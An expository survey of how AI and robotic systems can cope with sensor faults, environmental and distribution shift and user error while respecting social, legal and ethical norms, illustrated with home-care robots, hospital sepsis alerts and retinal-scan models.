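# Disruption mitigation for AI systems: coping with change and user error while keeping to stakeholders' norms

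## Disruptions, norms and resilience: the basic notions

Disruption mitigation for AI systems is the design of systems that keep working when a sensor fails, the surroundings change or a user makes a mistake, while still following standards of conduct. These systems act close to people, in homes, hospitals and vehicles, and people expect them to finish their tasks and also to respect privacy, obey the law and ask before acting on someone's behalf. The subject therefore combines engineering research on faults and recovery with research on how machines can follow human norms.

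A robot that assists a person at home shows how disruptions and norms interact. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a prototype from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) as its running example. The prototype adds AI components for perception, speech and planning to PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. Its intended user has mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project chose two tasks together with prospective users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding her of the steps, and it calls emergency support if there is a fire or if it finds her lying on the floor. For falls, later work added a check on whether the user assents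 to the call, out of respect for her autonomy.

Now suppose that the user has fallen and the robot's microphone is faulty. The robot asks whether it should call for help and picks up no reply. The user may be unconscious, she may have said yes, or she may have said that she slipped, is unhurt and does not want an ambulance crew in the house again. The robot would hear nothing in any of these cases, so it cannot tell which is true. If it calls, it may override the refusal of an adult who is entitled to refuse. If it does not call, it may leave an unconscious person on the floor. It could also send live video to a remote operator, who would quickly see what had happened, but this would let a stranger see her lying on her bathroom floor.

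The dead microphone is an ordinary engineering fault, and engineers know many ways to work around a lost sensor. But a workaround also affects people, and it can break a norm that the system kept while everything worked. The system may then recover its function in a way that the people around it would never have accepted.

The subject takes its name from the project DOMINOS, "Disruption Mitigation for Responsible AI". Radu Calinescu of the University of York leads the project, in which York's Institute for Safe Autonomy works with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a centre at the University of Toronto that studies technology and society. The research network Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) lists Thales UK, Critical Systems Labs Canada and Advai UK as further partners in its *International Partnerships*. The project aims to develop a method, with software tools, that people of different professions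 can use to build AI systems that respond to disruptions within the norms of those concerned. It has three main applications: DAISY, a robotic system for triage in hospital emergency departments (sorting patients by urgency); ALMI; and ASPEN, which deals with the health of forests. In *DOMINOS*, Calinescu, Marsso and Standen describe conversations with medics, carers, patients and robotics engineers about DAISY and ALMI, the two care applications, and with foresters, sociologists, ethicists and lawyers about ASPEN. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) credits the project with a toolkit, an open repository of use cases and a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading software engineering conference. All of this information comes from the team and its own network. When Calinescu, Marsso and Standen wrote, the study to validate the method with technical and non-technical users was still running.

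### What counts as a disruption

A disruption is a change in a system's sensors, surroundings or users' behaviour that takes the system outside the conditions its designers built it for.

A sensor may fail, like the dead microphone, but it may also drift slowly or be replaced by a part that reads differently. *RoboMAX*, a repository by Askarpour, Tsigkanos and colleagues of eleven example missions for research on robots that adapt themselves, lists the sources of uncertainty that robots face. These include imperfect sensing and, in a single entry, capabilities that stop working or newly appear. An upgrade can be disruptive too. A model that learned from the old camera's pictures may misread the new one's, and a sharper camera also records more of the user's private life.

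An environmental shift changes a machine's surroundings but not the machine itself. In one RoboMAX mission, robots take hospital patients' vital signs every two hours and must see all high-risk patients within the first 15 minutes. On a crowded ward, a robot may miss that limit because it keeps stopping to avoid collisions, even though nothing in it has failed. Such shifts can also build up over years, which is why Kang, in *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, argues that developers should treat environmental deviations as a central concern throughout development.

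A user error is an act or omission by a user that leads to a result neither she nor the designer intended. The ALMI user might hang a coat over the robot's camera, or forget that she hasn't eaten lunch and tell the robot she has. The term does not imply blame. A person with memory problems will almost certainly make such errors eventually, and a designer who does not expect them has misjudged the user.

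All three definitions refer to the conditions a system was designed for. Darkness is routine for a robot with an infrared camera but a disruption for one that sees only by visible light. Some researchers instead define disruptions by their effect. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025), a thesis on robots that learn tasks from human co-workers, counts as disruptive any event that degrades performance, whether it starts inside the system, as a defect does, or outside it. That definition is convenient for measurement, but it means that an event a good design absorbs without loss is not a disruption, so no system could be credited with withstanding one. Defining disruptions by design conditions avoids this problem.

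Much of the literature groups deliberate attacks with other disruptions. RAi UK's annual report lists adversarial attacks beside environmental shifts and human errors, and Rimawi includes them too. *Resilient Systems*, a page of CPS-VO, an online research community for machines under software control, extends its definition of a resilient system to malicious threats. But attacks need separate treatment, because an attacker can exploit the way a system responds to disruption. Microphones do not break more often because a robot treats silence as a request for help. But a burglar who learns that the robot unlocks the front door for an ambulance crew whenever it hears nothing has a reason to jam its microphone. A workaround that is safe against accidents may therefore help an intruder, so its safety against attacks needs a separate argument. The robot may be unable to tell a jammed microphone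 from a broken one, so the designer has to make the distinction when analysing the system.

Norms can also change while everything else stays the same. Suppose the ALMI user decides that she no longer wants the camera on in her bedroom. No sensor has failed, the flat hasn't changed, and she has made no mistake, but the robot violates the new norm if it behaves as it did before. Calinescu and colleagues treat adaptation to changing norms as a separate open problem, partly because a system would first have to detect that a norm had changed.

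### Norms and the people who hold them

A norm is a standard of conduct that people expect a system to meet, whether or not the law requires it. Researchers in this field classify norms as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural (SLEEC). The home robot example includes a norm of each kind.

- Social norms govern everyday dealings between people. The robot should not break in with a meal reminder while the user is busy with something private.
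- Legal norms carry the force of law. In the European Union the General Data Protection Regulation limits what the robot's operator may do with camera footage of the user and her visitors.
- Ethical norms concern what people owe one another. The robot should ask the user before it calls in outside help, since the decision is hers.
- Empathetic norms concern a person's feelings and condition. After a fall the robot should speak calmly and give a frightened person time to answer.
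- Cultural norms differ between communities. They may bear on how a machine should address an elderly woman, or on who may see her undressed.

The headings overlap. Asking the user before calling for help is an ethical norm, and it may also be a legal one if the call passes on information about the user's health. The scheme works better for finding norms that engineers would overlook than for classifying them, so a team that argues at length over which letter a norm belongs to is probably misusing it. The distinction between legal and other norms does matter in practice, because a legal norm binds the operator even if the user would waive it.

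Engineers usually receive norms as principles. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the ones that SLEEC rules support: human dignity, autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), privacy and cultural sensitivity. Calinescu and colleagues point out that such principles, also common in UNESCO and OECD recommendations, offer little guidance on what a particular machine should do in a particular home, so developers and stakeholders have to turn them into rules with explicit exceptions. The principles can also conflict. Transparency can reduce a user's privacy, and a safety constraint can limit her autonomy. Safety and autonomy conflict in the case of the fallen user even if the microphone works perfectly, since she may refuse help that she needs.

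A stakeholder is anyone who uses, operates, regulates or is affected by the system. For the home robot, stakeholders include the user, her family, her professional carers, the company that runs the service and the people who answer its emergency calls. In the United Kingdom they also include regulators such as the Care Quality Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. Some stakeholders never chose to deal with the robot, such as a visitor who walks through the camera's view, or a patient across town who waits longer because an ambulance has gone to a false alarm. These people are unlikely to attend a design workshop, so somebody there has to represent them.

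Stakeholders disagree, often for good reasons. The user's daughter may want the robot to call for help after every fall, while the user may want it to call only when she asks it to. Calinescu and colleagues propose that ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users work out the rules together. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, Calinescu and colleagues consider that a legitimate reason to cancel the project. They regard cancellation as a good result in that case because it keeps a machine that would violate human norms out of use.

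### Robustness: the changes a system can take

A system is robust if it keeps a required property despite a given range of disruptions. This definition is more useful than the looser everyday sense, roughly "hard to break", because a designer who uses it must name both the property and the range.

*A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems* (Zhang, Garlan and Kang, 2020) gives such a version. It models the machine $M$ and its environment $E$ as systems that move from state to state by performing actions, some of them shared, such as a button press. A trace is a sequence of observable actions, and $\mathrm{beh}(E)$ is the set of all traces the environment can produce. The formula $M \parallel E \models P$ means that the machine, running together with the environment, satisfies the property $P$. Ordinary verification checks only this, assuming that the environment behaves as expected.

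Zhang and colleagues then add a set $\delta$ of traces that the expected environment would never produce but that the machine permits. These are the deviations. The machine is robust against $\delta$ if $M \parallel E' \models P$ holds for every environment $E'$ whose behaviour, over the actions it shares with the machine, is exactly

$$\mathrm{beh}(E') = \mathrm{beh}(E) \cup \delta .$$

The robustness of the machine, written $\Delta(M, E, P)$, is the largest such set. Robustness defined this way is a collection of sequences that one can list and inspect, rather than a score. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) develops the same idea and describes $\Delta$ as the system's safe operating envelope, meaning that the property holds as long as the environment stays inside it.

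Their worked example is a radiotherapy machine like the Therac-25, whose failures caused fatal overdoses. The machine can deliver an electron beam or X-rays, and the X-ray mode uses roughly 100 times the current. In X-ray mode, the machine's spreader must be in the beam's path to weaken it. The required property is that the machine is in electron mode whenever it delivers a beam with the spreader out of place. A therapist who works as expected presses X or E to choose the mode, then Enter to confirm, then B to fire. The property holds when this therapist is the environment.

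Now the therapist presses X by mistake, notices, presses Up to go back, and continues with E, Enter and B. Each correction is sensible, but the machine needs time to switch modes. If the therapist presses B before the switch is complete, the patient receives the X-ray beam without the spreader. In a redesigned interface, B has no effect until the switch has finished. Zhang and colleagues' tool compares the two designs and returns traces, including X, Up, E, Enter, B, under which the new design keeps the property and the old one does not. They note that running the usual check on the redesign, with no assumptions about the therapist, would often be less useful because it may find some other mistake and the designer would learn nothing about the first.

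The definition allows $P$ to be a norm as well as a physical safety property. In the case of the fallen user, suppose that one design calls for help whenever it hears no answer, another waits, and the deviation is a microphone that delivers only silence. The calling design is robust against this deviation for the property "an unconscious user gets a call within four minutes", and the waiting design is robust for the property "no call goes out against the user's refusal". Neither is robust for the other property. We can therefore say whether the robot is robust against microphone failure only once somebody has named the property, and choosing it is a decision about the user's interests. Zhang and colleagues anticipate something close to this when they suggest comparing the deviations under which a system can guarantee each of several properties, some more critical than others.

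The definition has two limits that matter for AI systems. It needs an explicit model of the machine and of the expected environment, which is much easier to write for a row of buttons than for a kitchen. It also covers only deviations in the environment, so it excludes a fault inside the machine unless the modeller treats the faulty part as environment. To analyse the dead microphone, for example, the modeller has to place the microphone in $E$ and treat "no sound received" as an action that reaches the machine from outside. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) repeats a list of five kinds of robustness that separates faults from unpredictable environments. The other three concern inputs and outputs, system parameters and real-time implementation.

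Control engineers have an older notion, on which a system is robust if a small disturbance of its input causes only a small change in its output. Zhang and colleagues consider it a poor fit for software, whose behaviour changes in discrete steps, and examples involving norms support their view. If the robot misses the word "don't" in "don't call anyone", the disturbance is tiny, but the result is the opposite of what the user asked for. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems* adapts the notion to software by keeping the requirement about small disturbances and adding that the effect of a temporary disturbance must disappear within finitely many steps.

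### Resilience: the course of a recovery

Resilience is withstanding, adapting to and recovering from disruptions, and it allows for a temporary loss of performance. The usual picture is a curve. Let $Q(t)$ be the system's performance at time $t$ and $Q_0$ its normal level. A disruption strikes at $t_0$, and performance returns to normal at $t_1$. Three quantities describe the dip:

$$\text{depth} = Q_0 - \min_t Q(t), \qquad \text{duration} = t_1 - t_0, \qquad \text{lost area} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \bigl(Q_0 - Q(t)\bigr)\,dt .$$

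Depth is similar to overshoot in control theory (how far a signal swings past its target), and duration is similar to settling time (how long the signal takes to come to rest). The 2021 framework for programs in unpredictable environments can express both.

In an invented example, a home robot's performance is the share of due care tasks it completes on time. Its normal level is 90%, and four tasks are due each hour. At 10:00 the microphone fails and performance drops to 40%, because the user can no longer answer the robot's questions. The robot switches to a touch screen. Performance stays at 40% for two hours while the user gets used to tapping her answers, then climbs steadily to 90% by 16:00, when a technician also fits a new microphone. The depth is 50 percentage points and the duration is 6 hours. The lost area is 50 × 2 for the flat stretch plus ½ × 50 × 4 for the climb, or 200 percentage-point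 hours. At four tasks an hour, the robot misses eight more tasks than usual.

A second robot responds differently to the same failure. After half an hour it begins to stream video from every room to a remote operator, who reads the user's gestures and tells the robot what she wants. Performance is back at 90% by 11:30. The depth is again 50 points, but the duration is only 1.5 hours and the lost area is 50 × 0.5 plus ½ × 50 × 1, which comes to 50 percentage-point hours, or two missed tasks. Judged by the curve, the second robot is much more resilient than the first. However, its user had agreed to a camera that detects falls but not to being watched by a person, and the operator watched her until the technician came at 16:00.

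| Response to the failed microphone | Depth (points) | Duration (hours) | Lost area (point-hours) | Lost area if service during the video stream earns no credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch screen | 50 | 6 | 200 | 200 |
| Video to a remote operator | 50 | 1.5 | 50 | 520 |

The last column repeats the sum but counts tasks only when the robot does them within the user's norms. For the video plan, the first half hour still contributes 25 point-hours, but the 5.5 hours of streaming now add 90 × 5.5 = 495, which reverses the ranking.

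Giving no credit at all is a crude correction, but giving partial credit has its own problem. If a task done under surveillance earned, say, 60% of the credit, enough completed tasks would outweigh the breach, and the designer would have decided how much the user's privacy counts without consulting her. Discarding every plan that breaks a norm and comparing curves among the rest seems the better default, though it doesn't help when every available plan breaks some norm, as may happen with the fallen user.

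Choosing what to plot as performance involves a value judgement, even if nobody intends one. Rimawi measures performance by how much of the work the robot does without human help, which makes sense for an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from demonstrations. On that measure, software agents that chose recovery actions shortened the recovery and reduced the robot's dependence on people. The agents' extra computation also raised carbon dioxide emissions, which was apparent because Rimawi recorded emissions separately. If the same measure were applied to the home robot, each question to the user would count as a loss of performance, although the norm requires the robot to ask her.

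Performance also need not return to its original level. Rimawi's model has a steady state, a disruptive state and a final state. In the final state, a system that learns while it works may perform worse than before, even though the cause of the disruption has gone, because it has forgotten part of what it had learned. Duration then has no end point unless someone decides what level of performance is acceptable. The CPS-VO definition allows for this by referring to an accepted level of normal operation. It doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable, though for a home robot the user would ideally have a say.

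Measuring a disruption by lost area also means choosing to treat a 10-point loss over five hours and a 50-point loss over one hour as equal. That may be fair for meal reminders, but it is not for fall detection, because someone who falls during a short total outage gets no help.

Two related terms describe particular shapes of the curve. Graceful degradation means that a system sheds functions in a planned order as conditions worsen, keeping the most important ones longest. Antifragility means that a system performs better after a disruption than before it.

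Whether a temporary violation is tolerable depends on the norm. Askarpour and colleagues distinguish self-healing, in which a disturbance causes at most a temporary violation of a property, from self-protection, in which the system maintains a safety property continuously. A late meal reminder is a temporary violation, and the robot can make up for it with an apology and a hot lunch. But if a stranger sees video of a woman on her bathroom floor, the robot can't undo the violation of her privacy. For norms like this, a designer has to require robustness, because recovery comes too late.

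## Changed sensors and shifted environments

A designer can require robustness for a norm only if somebody will notice when the system's perception goes wrong. The dead microphone in the case of the fallen user is easy to notice because the sound stops, but most changes to sensors and surroundings leave the data flowing. A new camera still sends pictures and the model still returns answers at the usual speed, but more of the answers are wrong. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. His example is a lender that gradually moves into a new group of customers. Its credit-scoring model still scores every application on time, but the decisions get worse. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running will not detect this.

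### Forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model meets in use and the data its developers trained it on. Write $X$ for the input, such as a scan or a camera image, and $Y$ for the outcome that the model predicts, such as a disease or whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

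In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while the relationship between inputs and outputs $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes an urban hospital that buys primary care practices in the countryside and then admits a different mix of patients. Covariate shift also occurs when a car's training images came from a dry, sunny region and its owner drives it over a snowy mountain pass. A person in the snow is still a pedestrian, but the training data contained few such images.

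In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, $P(Y)$, change while each outcome looks the same as before. Finlayson and colleagues cite software for reading chest X-rays that transferred badly between hospitals, where the rates and types of pneumonia differed. The difference in rates is label shift. On the road, suppose a city opens a network of cycle lanes and the number of cyclists triples. Cyclists look the same as before, but a model that learned to label a blurred upright shape as a pedestrian, because pedestrians used to be far more common, will now be wrong more often.

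In concept shift, the relation $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, so a model fitted before doctors widely prescribed them will overestimate the risk of many patients who take them. Similarly, suppose a country changes its traffic law so that drivers must give way to anyone waiting to cross a side road. A person at the kerb looks the same to the car's camera as before, but is now much more likely to step out.

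Operators can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, and usually label shift too, because a different mix of outcomes produces a different mix of inputs. Concept shift can leave the mix of inputs unchanged, in which case operators can't detect it until they see outcomes.

### The sepsis alert of April 2020

Real events tend to combine these forms. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts and the hospital switched them off. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the decision to dataset shift. The pandemic had changed both who was in hospital (covariate shift) and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept shift).

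Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the weeks that fell three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

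These figures confirm what the nurses reported, but they do not show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker on average, so a good model would also have produced alerts for a higher share of them. The departure of healthier patients can't have raised the total number of alerts, though. The extra alerts must have come from new patients or from existing patients who deteriorated, and some may have been correct. Switching off the alerts was still defensible, because many hospitals build their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, and that response was wrong for much of what staff were seeing.

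### Sudden failure, slow drift and planned replacement

The speed of a change determines what a monitor should compare the data with. When mud covers a car's camera, the picture differs sharply from the one a second earlier, so a comparison over a few seconds is enough. When a lens clouds gradually over two years, today's pictures look like yesterday's, so the monitor needs a fixed reference, such as pictures from the camera's first month. If the monitor refreshes its reference every week, the reference will drift with the lens and the alarm will never sound.

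A planned sensor replacement should be the easiest change to handle because someone knows the date in advance. The owner can run the old and new devices side by side and test the model before anyone relies on it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a model in any new setting first run with its output hidden from clinicians. But the people who order a new device often don't know which models depend on the old one.

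Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe two cases in which a change at the Mayo Clinic disrupted an algorithm. The clinic, a large US hospital group, runs 17 radiology algorithms of its own, which process more than 10,000 jobs a week. In the first case, staff changed the text label on a series of brain scans. The software that forwards scans by label no longer recognised the series, and the weekly job count for an algorithm that traces nerve fibres fell to zero. In the second, the clinic installed a new type of CT scanner, whose large images and thin slices overloaded an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck. The algorithm crashed more and more often during 2024, but each crash looked different, and the team found the pattern only at the annual review. Specialists had to outline the arteries by hand, which raised the median turnaround from 19 to 44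 minutes.

### How a shift is detected

The simplest check is to count jobs. As the Mayo case shows, a weekly count reveals a broken connection that image-quality analysis cannot find, because there are no images to analyse.

The next step compares the statistics of recent inputs with those of a reference set. For a single number, such as average image brightness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is a common choice:

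$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right| ,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of images with brightness $x$ or less. If 30% of the reference images are darker than some level and 55% of this week's are, $D$ is at least 0.25. Cook and colleagues use this test among others, and they also have simpler alerts for a scanner model that has never appeared before or a setting outside its previous range.

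A hospital record has dozens of fields and an image has millions of pixels, so testing each one separately is impractical. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, compress the data first. They studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. They run both the reference records and the recent ones through a trained classifier and compare the two sets of outputs. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on a similarity score $k$ between two records:

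$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)] .$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ come from the reference set, and $b$ and $b'$ from the recent one. If both sets follow the same distribution, records are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. The method does not require data on who died, so it can run immediately.

Surprisingly, the detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive version. At another hospital, it did find shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. A window that is too long can average out a real shift. The detector found none over the pandemic as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

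These tests compare whole groups of inputs. A robot or a car also needs to know whether the particular image in front of it is unfamiliar. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, score individual chest X-rays. They tested a monitoring service for two commercial AI products on past images from two NHS trusts, which are groups of public hospitals in the United Kingdom. A separate model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, a statistical method reduces the list to a short summary $z$, and the score is

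$$T^2 = (z-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average summary and $S$ records how the summaries normally vary. The score is high if an image deviates in a direction in which X-rays rarely vary. The researchers set the alarm threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the scores. On the images that set it, such a threshold flags a little under a tenth by construction, even if nothing is wrong, so the flagged share alone means little. It is more informative that most of the flagged X-rays had quality problems that staff could correct.

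Luis and colleagues also track the answers of the AI products. For each finding, they estimate from the patient's age and sex the probability $p$ that the product reports it in normal operation. A running score then rises with each positive report and falls with each negative one. In the usual form of this chart, the steps for detecting a doubling of the odds are

$$+\ln\frac{2}{1+p}\ \text{ (positive report)}, \qquad -\ln(1+p)\ \text{ (negative report)},$$

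and the score never goes below zero. With $p = 10\%$, a positive report adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. In normal operation the score therefore loses about 0.26 over ten patients and stays near zero. If the odds double, about 18% of reports are positive, and the score gains about 0.3 over ten patients until it crosses the alarm line. The two products' answers stayed stable for most findings. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring but not that its alarms mark harmful shifts. Some of its authors also work for Newton's Tree, the company whose platform they tested.

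The last step, comparing predictions with what happened, is the only one that can reliably reveal concept shift, but it is slow. The Toronto model predicts up to two weeks ahead, and outcomes take longer to appear in hospital records. Where the AI works alone, outcomes may never become known. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems that clear healthy-looking X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists reread a random sample. If such a system clears 1,000 X-rays a week and 1% of them show disease that it missed, a radiologist who rereads 50 a week will find one missed case every two weeks on average. It could therefore take months to notice that the rate had doubled.

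Agreement between doctors and the AI is quicker to collect than outcomes, but it is a poor substitute for them. Over ten sessions across three months, agreement stayed level at one trust in the FAMOS study and rose at the other, although no vendor had updated its product. Luis and colleagues suspect that the readers had begun to accept the AI's answers more readily. Anyone using agreement to measure accuracy would have recorded that rise as an improvement.

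### False alarms when shifts are rare

Suppose a hospital tests for shift every week. A harmful shift begins in one week out of 100, the test catches 90% of them, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks. Over 1,000 weeks there are 10 harmful shifts and 9 correct alarms. The 990 normal weeks produce 49.5 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 49.5} \approx 15\% .$$

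More than five in six alarms are false, even though the test looks accurate. Staff who investigate the false alarms will learn to ignore alarms, including the real ones.

If the hospital acts only when a second test on fresh data also raises an alarm, it confirms 8.1 real shifts and 2.5 false ones, so 77% of confirmed alarms are real. Requiring the second alarm delays action and roughly doubles the number of missed shifts. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a flu season that sets off the test in one week will probably set it off in the next.

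Running several monitors together raises the chance of a false alarm. Luis and colleagues set each chart's alarm threshold by simulation so that the chart has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. A product that reports ten findings needs 20 charts, one for over-reporting and one for under-reporting of each finding. If the charts were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

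A car has far more opportunities to be wrong. If it scores ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000 as unfamiliar, it flags 36 an hour. Consecutive images are similar, so these false flags would cluster into fewer episodes, but braking at each episode would still endanger the traffic behind. Limiting false flags to one in 100 hours would require an error rate of one in 3.6 million images. Developers therefore usually make the car wait for several flagged images in a row, or for confirmation from a second sensor, before it reacts.

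Declines in performance may well be common over several years even though a harmful change in any given week is rare. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this is not an estimate for pathology tools. The article also recommends separate warning and stop thresholds. That fits the arithmetic above, because a hospital can tolerate many false warnings if each takes only an hour of someone's time, but few false stops.

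### Repairing perception

Redundant sensors let a system keep working when one is unavailable. A car whose camera faces the low sun can still measure distances with radar, though radar can't detect whether a traffic light is red. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, go further and infer a missing reading from other kinds of reading. Their robot competed in a challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which robots assess casualties from a distance. Separate detectors look for bleeding, breathing trouble, wounds and alertness. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities on the links between them, combines the results. The team had no training data for mass casualties, so three emergency medicine experts supplied the links. For example, if a leg is amputated, the probability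 of severe bleeding is between 0.8 and 0.95.

The team tested the robot on 20 simulated casualties (volunteers and mannequins), with nine items to report for each. Using the detectors alone, the robot reported 55 of the 180 items and got 25 right (14% of all items). With the network, it reported 171 and got 96 right (53%). Wrong answers also rose, from 30 to 75, because the network supplies an answer where the detectors gave none. Whether that is an improvement depends on how medics use the answers. A medic would know to check an item left blank, but might move on to someone else if the robot wrongly reported "no severe bleeding". The study also did not compare the network with a rule that always reports the most common finding, which could do quite well on items such as head wounds.

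The network handles a missing signal much better than an unreliable one. When a detector reports nothing, the network averages over the possible values, but it treats any reported label as certain because the detectors supply no confidence scores. Suppose severe bleeding has a probability of 0.9 with an amputation and 0.1 without one, and the camera software reports an amputation. The network returns 90%, but if only 60% of such reports are correct, the correct probability is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$. Rusiecki and colleagues plan to add confidence scores, though these would not settle what a norm-based rule should do with a doubtful reading. Redundancy also fails when all the sensors share a fault, and a hardware failure before deployment forced the team to leave a third mission out of its analysis.

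Recalibration corrects a systematic error and leaves the model alone. If a new thermometer reads half a degree high, the operator subtracts half a degree. Label shift has a similar correction, since the model's odds only need scaling by the change in how common the outcome is. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of pneumonia in a hospital where 5% of scanned patients have the disease, and another hospital, where 2% have it, adopts the model. The corrected odds are

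$$\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.05/0.95} \approx 0.097 ,$$

which is a risk of about 9%. This works only if pneumonia looks the same in both hospitals. It also keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it can't help a model that has begun to rank the wrong patients highest.

When a sensor changes, a developer may be able to retrain only the part of the system that interprets its signal. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built for this purpose at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of 15 classes, covering tissue types, signs of disease and image artefacts. A second network reads only the map and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist. The first network learned from 877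 scans on which people had outlined the tissues in a few slices, and the second learned from 14,884 scans with known diagnoses.

The team then tested the system on scans from another manufacturer's device. The mapping network mislabeled the unfamiliar texture as extra layers of retina, and nearly half of the referrals were wrong. The team outlined tissues on 152 scans from the new device, retrained the mapping network on both old and new scans, and left the referral network unchanged. The third row of the table comes from a smaller feasibility study with a device whose images looked more like those from the original device.

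| Scanner | Test cases | Wrong referrals before retraining | New scans with outlined tissues | Wrong referrals after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Topcon) | 997 | 5.5% | none | no retraining |
| Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The Spectralis result is the best evidence for this kind of repair, because the patients came from the same hospital and the main change was the device. It rests on 4 errors in 116 cases, so the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 1% and 9%. Splitting the system into two networks did not increase errors on the original device, where a single network trained directly on the scans also had a 5.5% error rate. De Fauw and colleagues note that the approach works only if the map contains all the information needed for the diagnosis. They also trained five copies of the mapping network, which disagreed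 strongly about a scan from the unfamiliar device. Such disagreement could serve as another warning signal.

A home robot could use the same division. Its perception software would turn camera images into events such as "a person is lying on the floor", and its rules would refer only to those events. If the camera were replaced, the company would retrain the perception software and keep the rules it had agreed on with the user.

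Retraining normally needs labels, which are expensive, so researchers have tried to update models with unlabelled data. One common approach trains the model so that its internal summaries of old and new data look alike, in the hope that what it learned from the old data will carry over. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tests this on sepsis prediction in intensive care. The study considers 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, of whom 11 develop sepsis. A model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 misses one more case and raises seven more false alarms on these patients than it would have on patients from 2008 to 2010. In this study, adding 1,500 unlabelled records from 2017 to 2019 to training data from 2008 to 2016 gave about the same performance as ordinary training on the 2008 to 2016 data alone.

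Subasri and colleagues use unlabelled data to decide when to update a model and labelled data to update it. In a simulation on past records, they retrained their model on the previous 60 days of data whenever the detector found a shift. They report that during the pandemic this raised the model's AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A gain of 0.44 would mean that the unchanged model scored at most 0.56, but they also report scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main diagnosis groups they describe. An improvement is plausible, but the reported size is too large to rely on. Longer training also made the model forget what it had learned from older data.

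*High Time for Pathology AI* advises staff to investigate the cause of a shift before retraining the model. Retraining would not have helped the Mayo Clinic's nerve-fibre algorithm, whose only problem was that nobody was sending it scans. Retraining also produces a different model, which someone has to approve again.

### Unequal degradation

Suppose a hospital's AI reads scans for 9,500 patients in a majority group and 500 in a minority group. Before a change of scanner, it is right for 90% of the majority and 88% of the minority, or 89.9% overall. Afterwards, it is right for 91% of the majority and 70% of the minority, or 89.95% overall. A monitor that tracks overall accuracy would record no loss, even though minority patients now get 90 more wrong readings.

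This breaks a norm most people hold about medical care, that the quality of a patient's treatment should not depend on the group she belongs to. It can also undermine other norms. For example, a care company might fit its home robots with a new microphone that works well for most users but picks up slurred speech badly. The robots would then be more likely to miss a refusal from a user who has had a stroke, so saying no would protect her less than it protects her neighbour.

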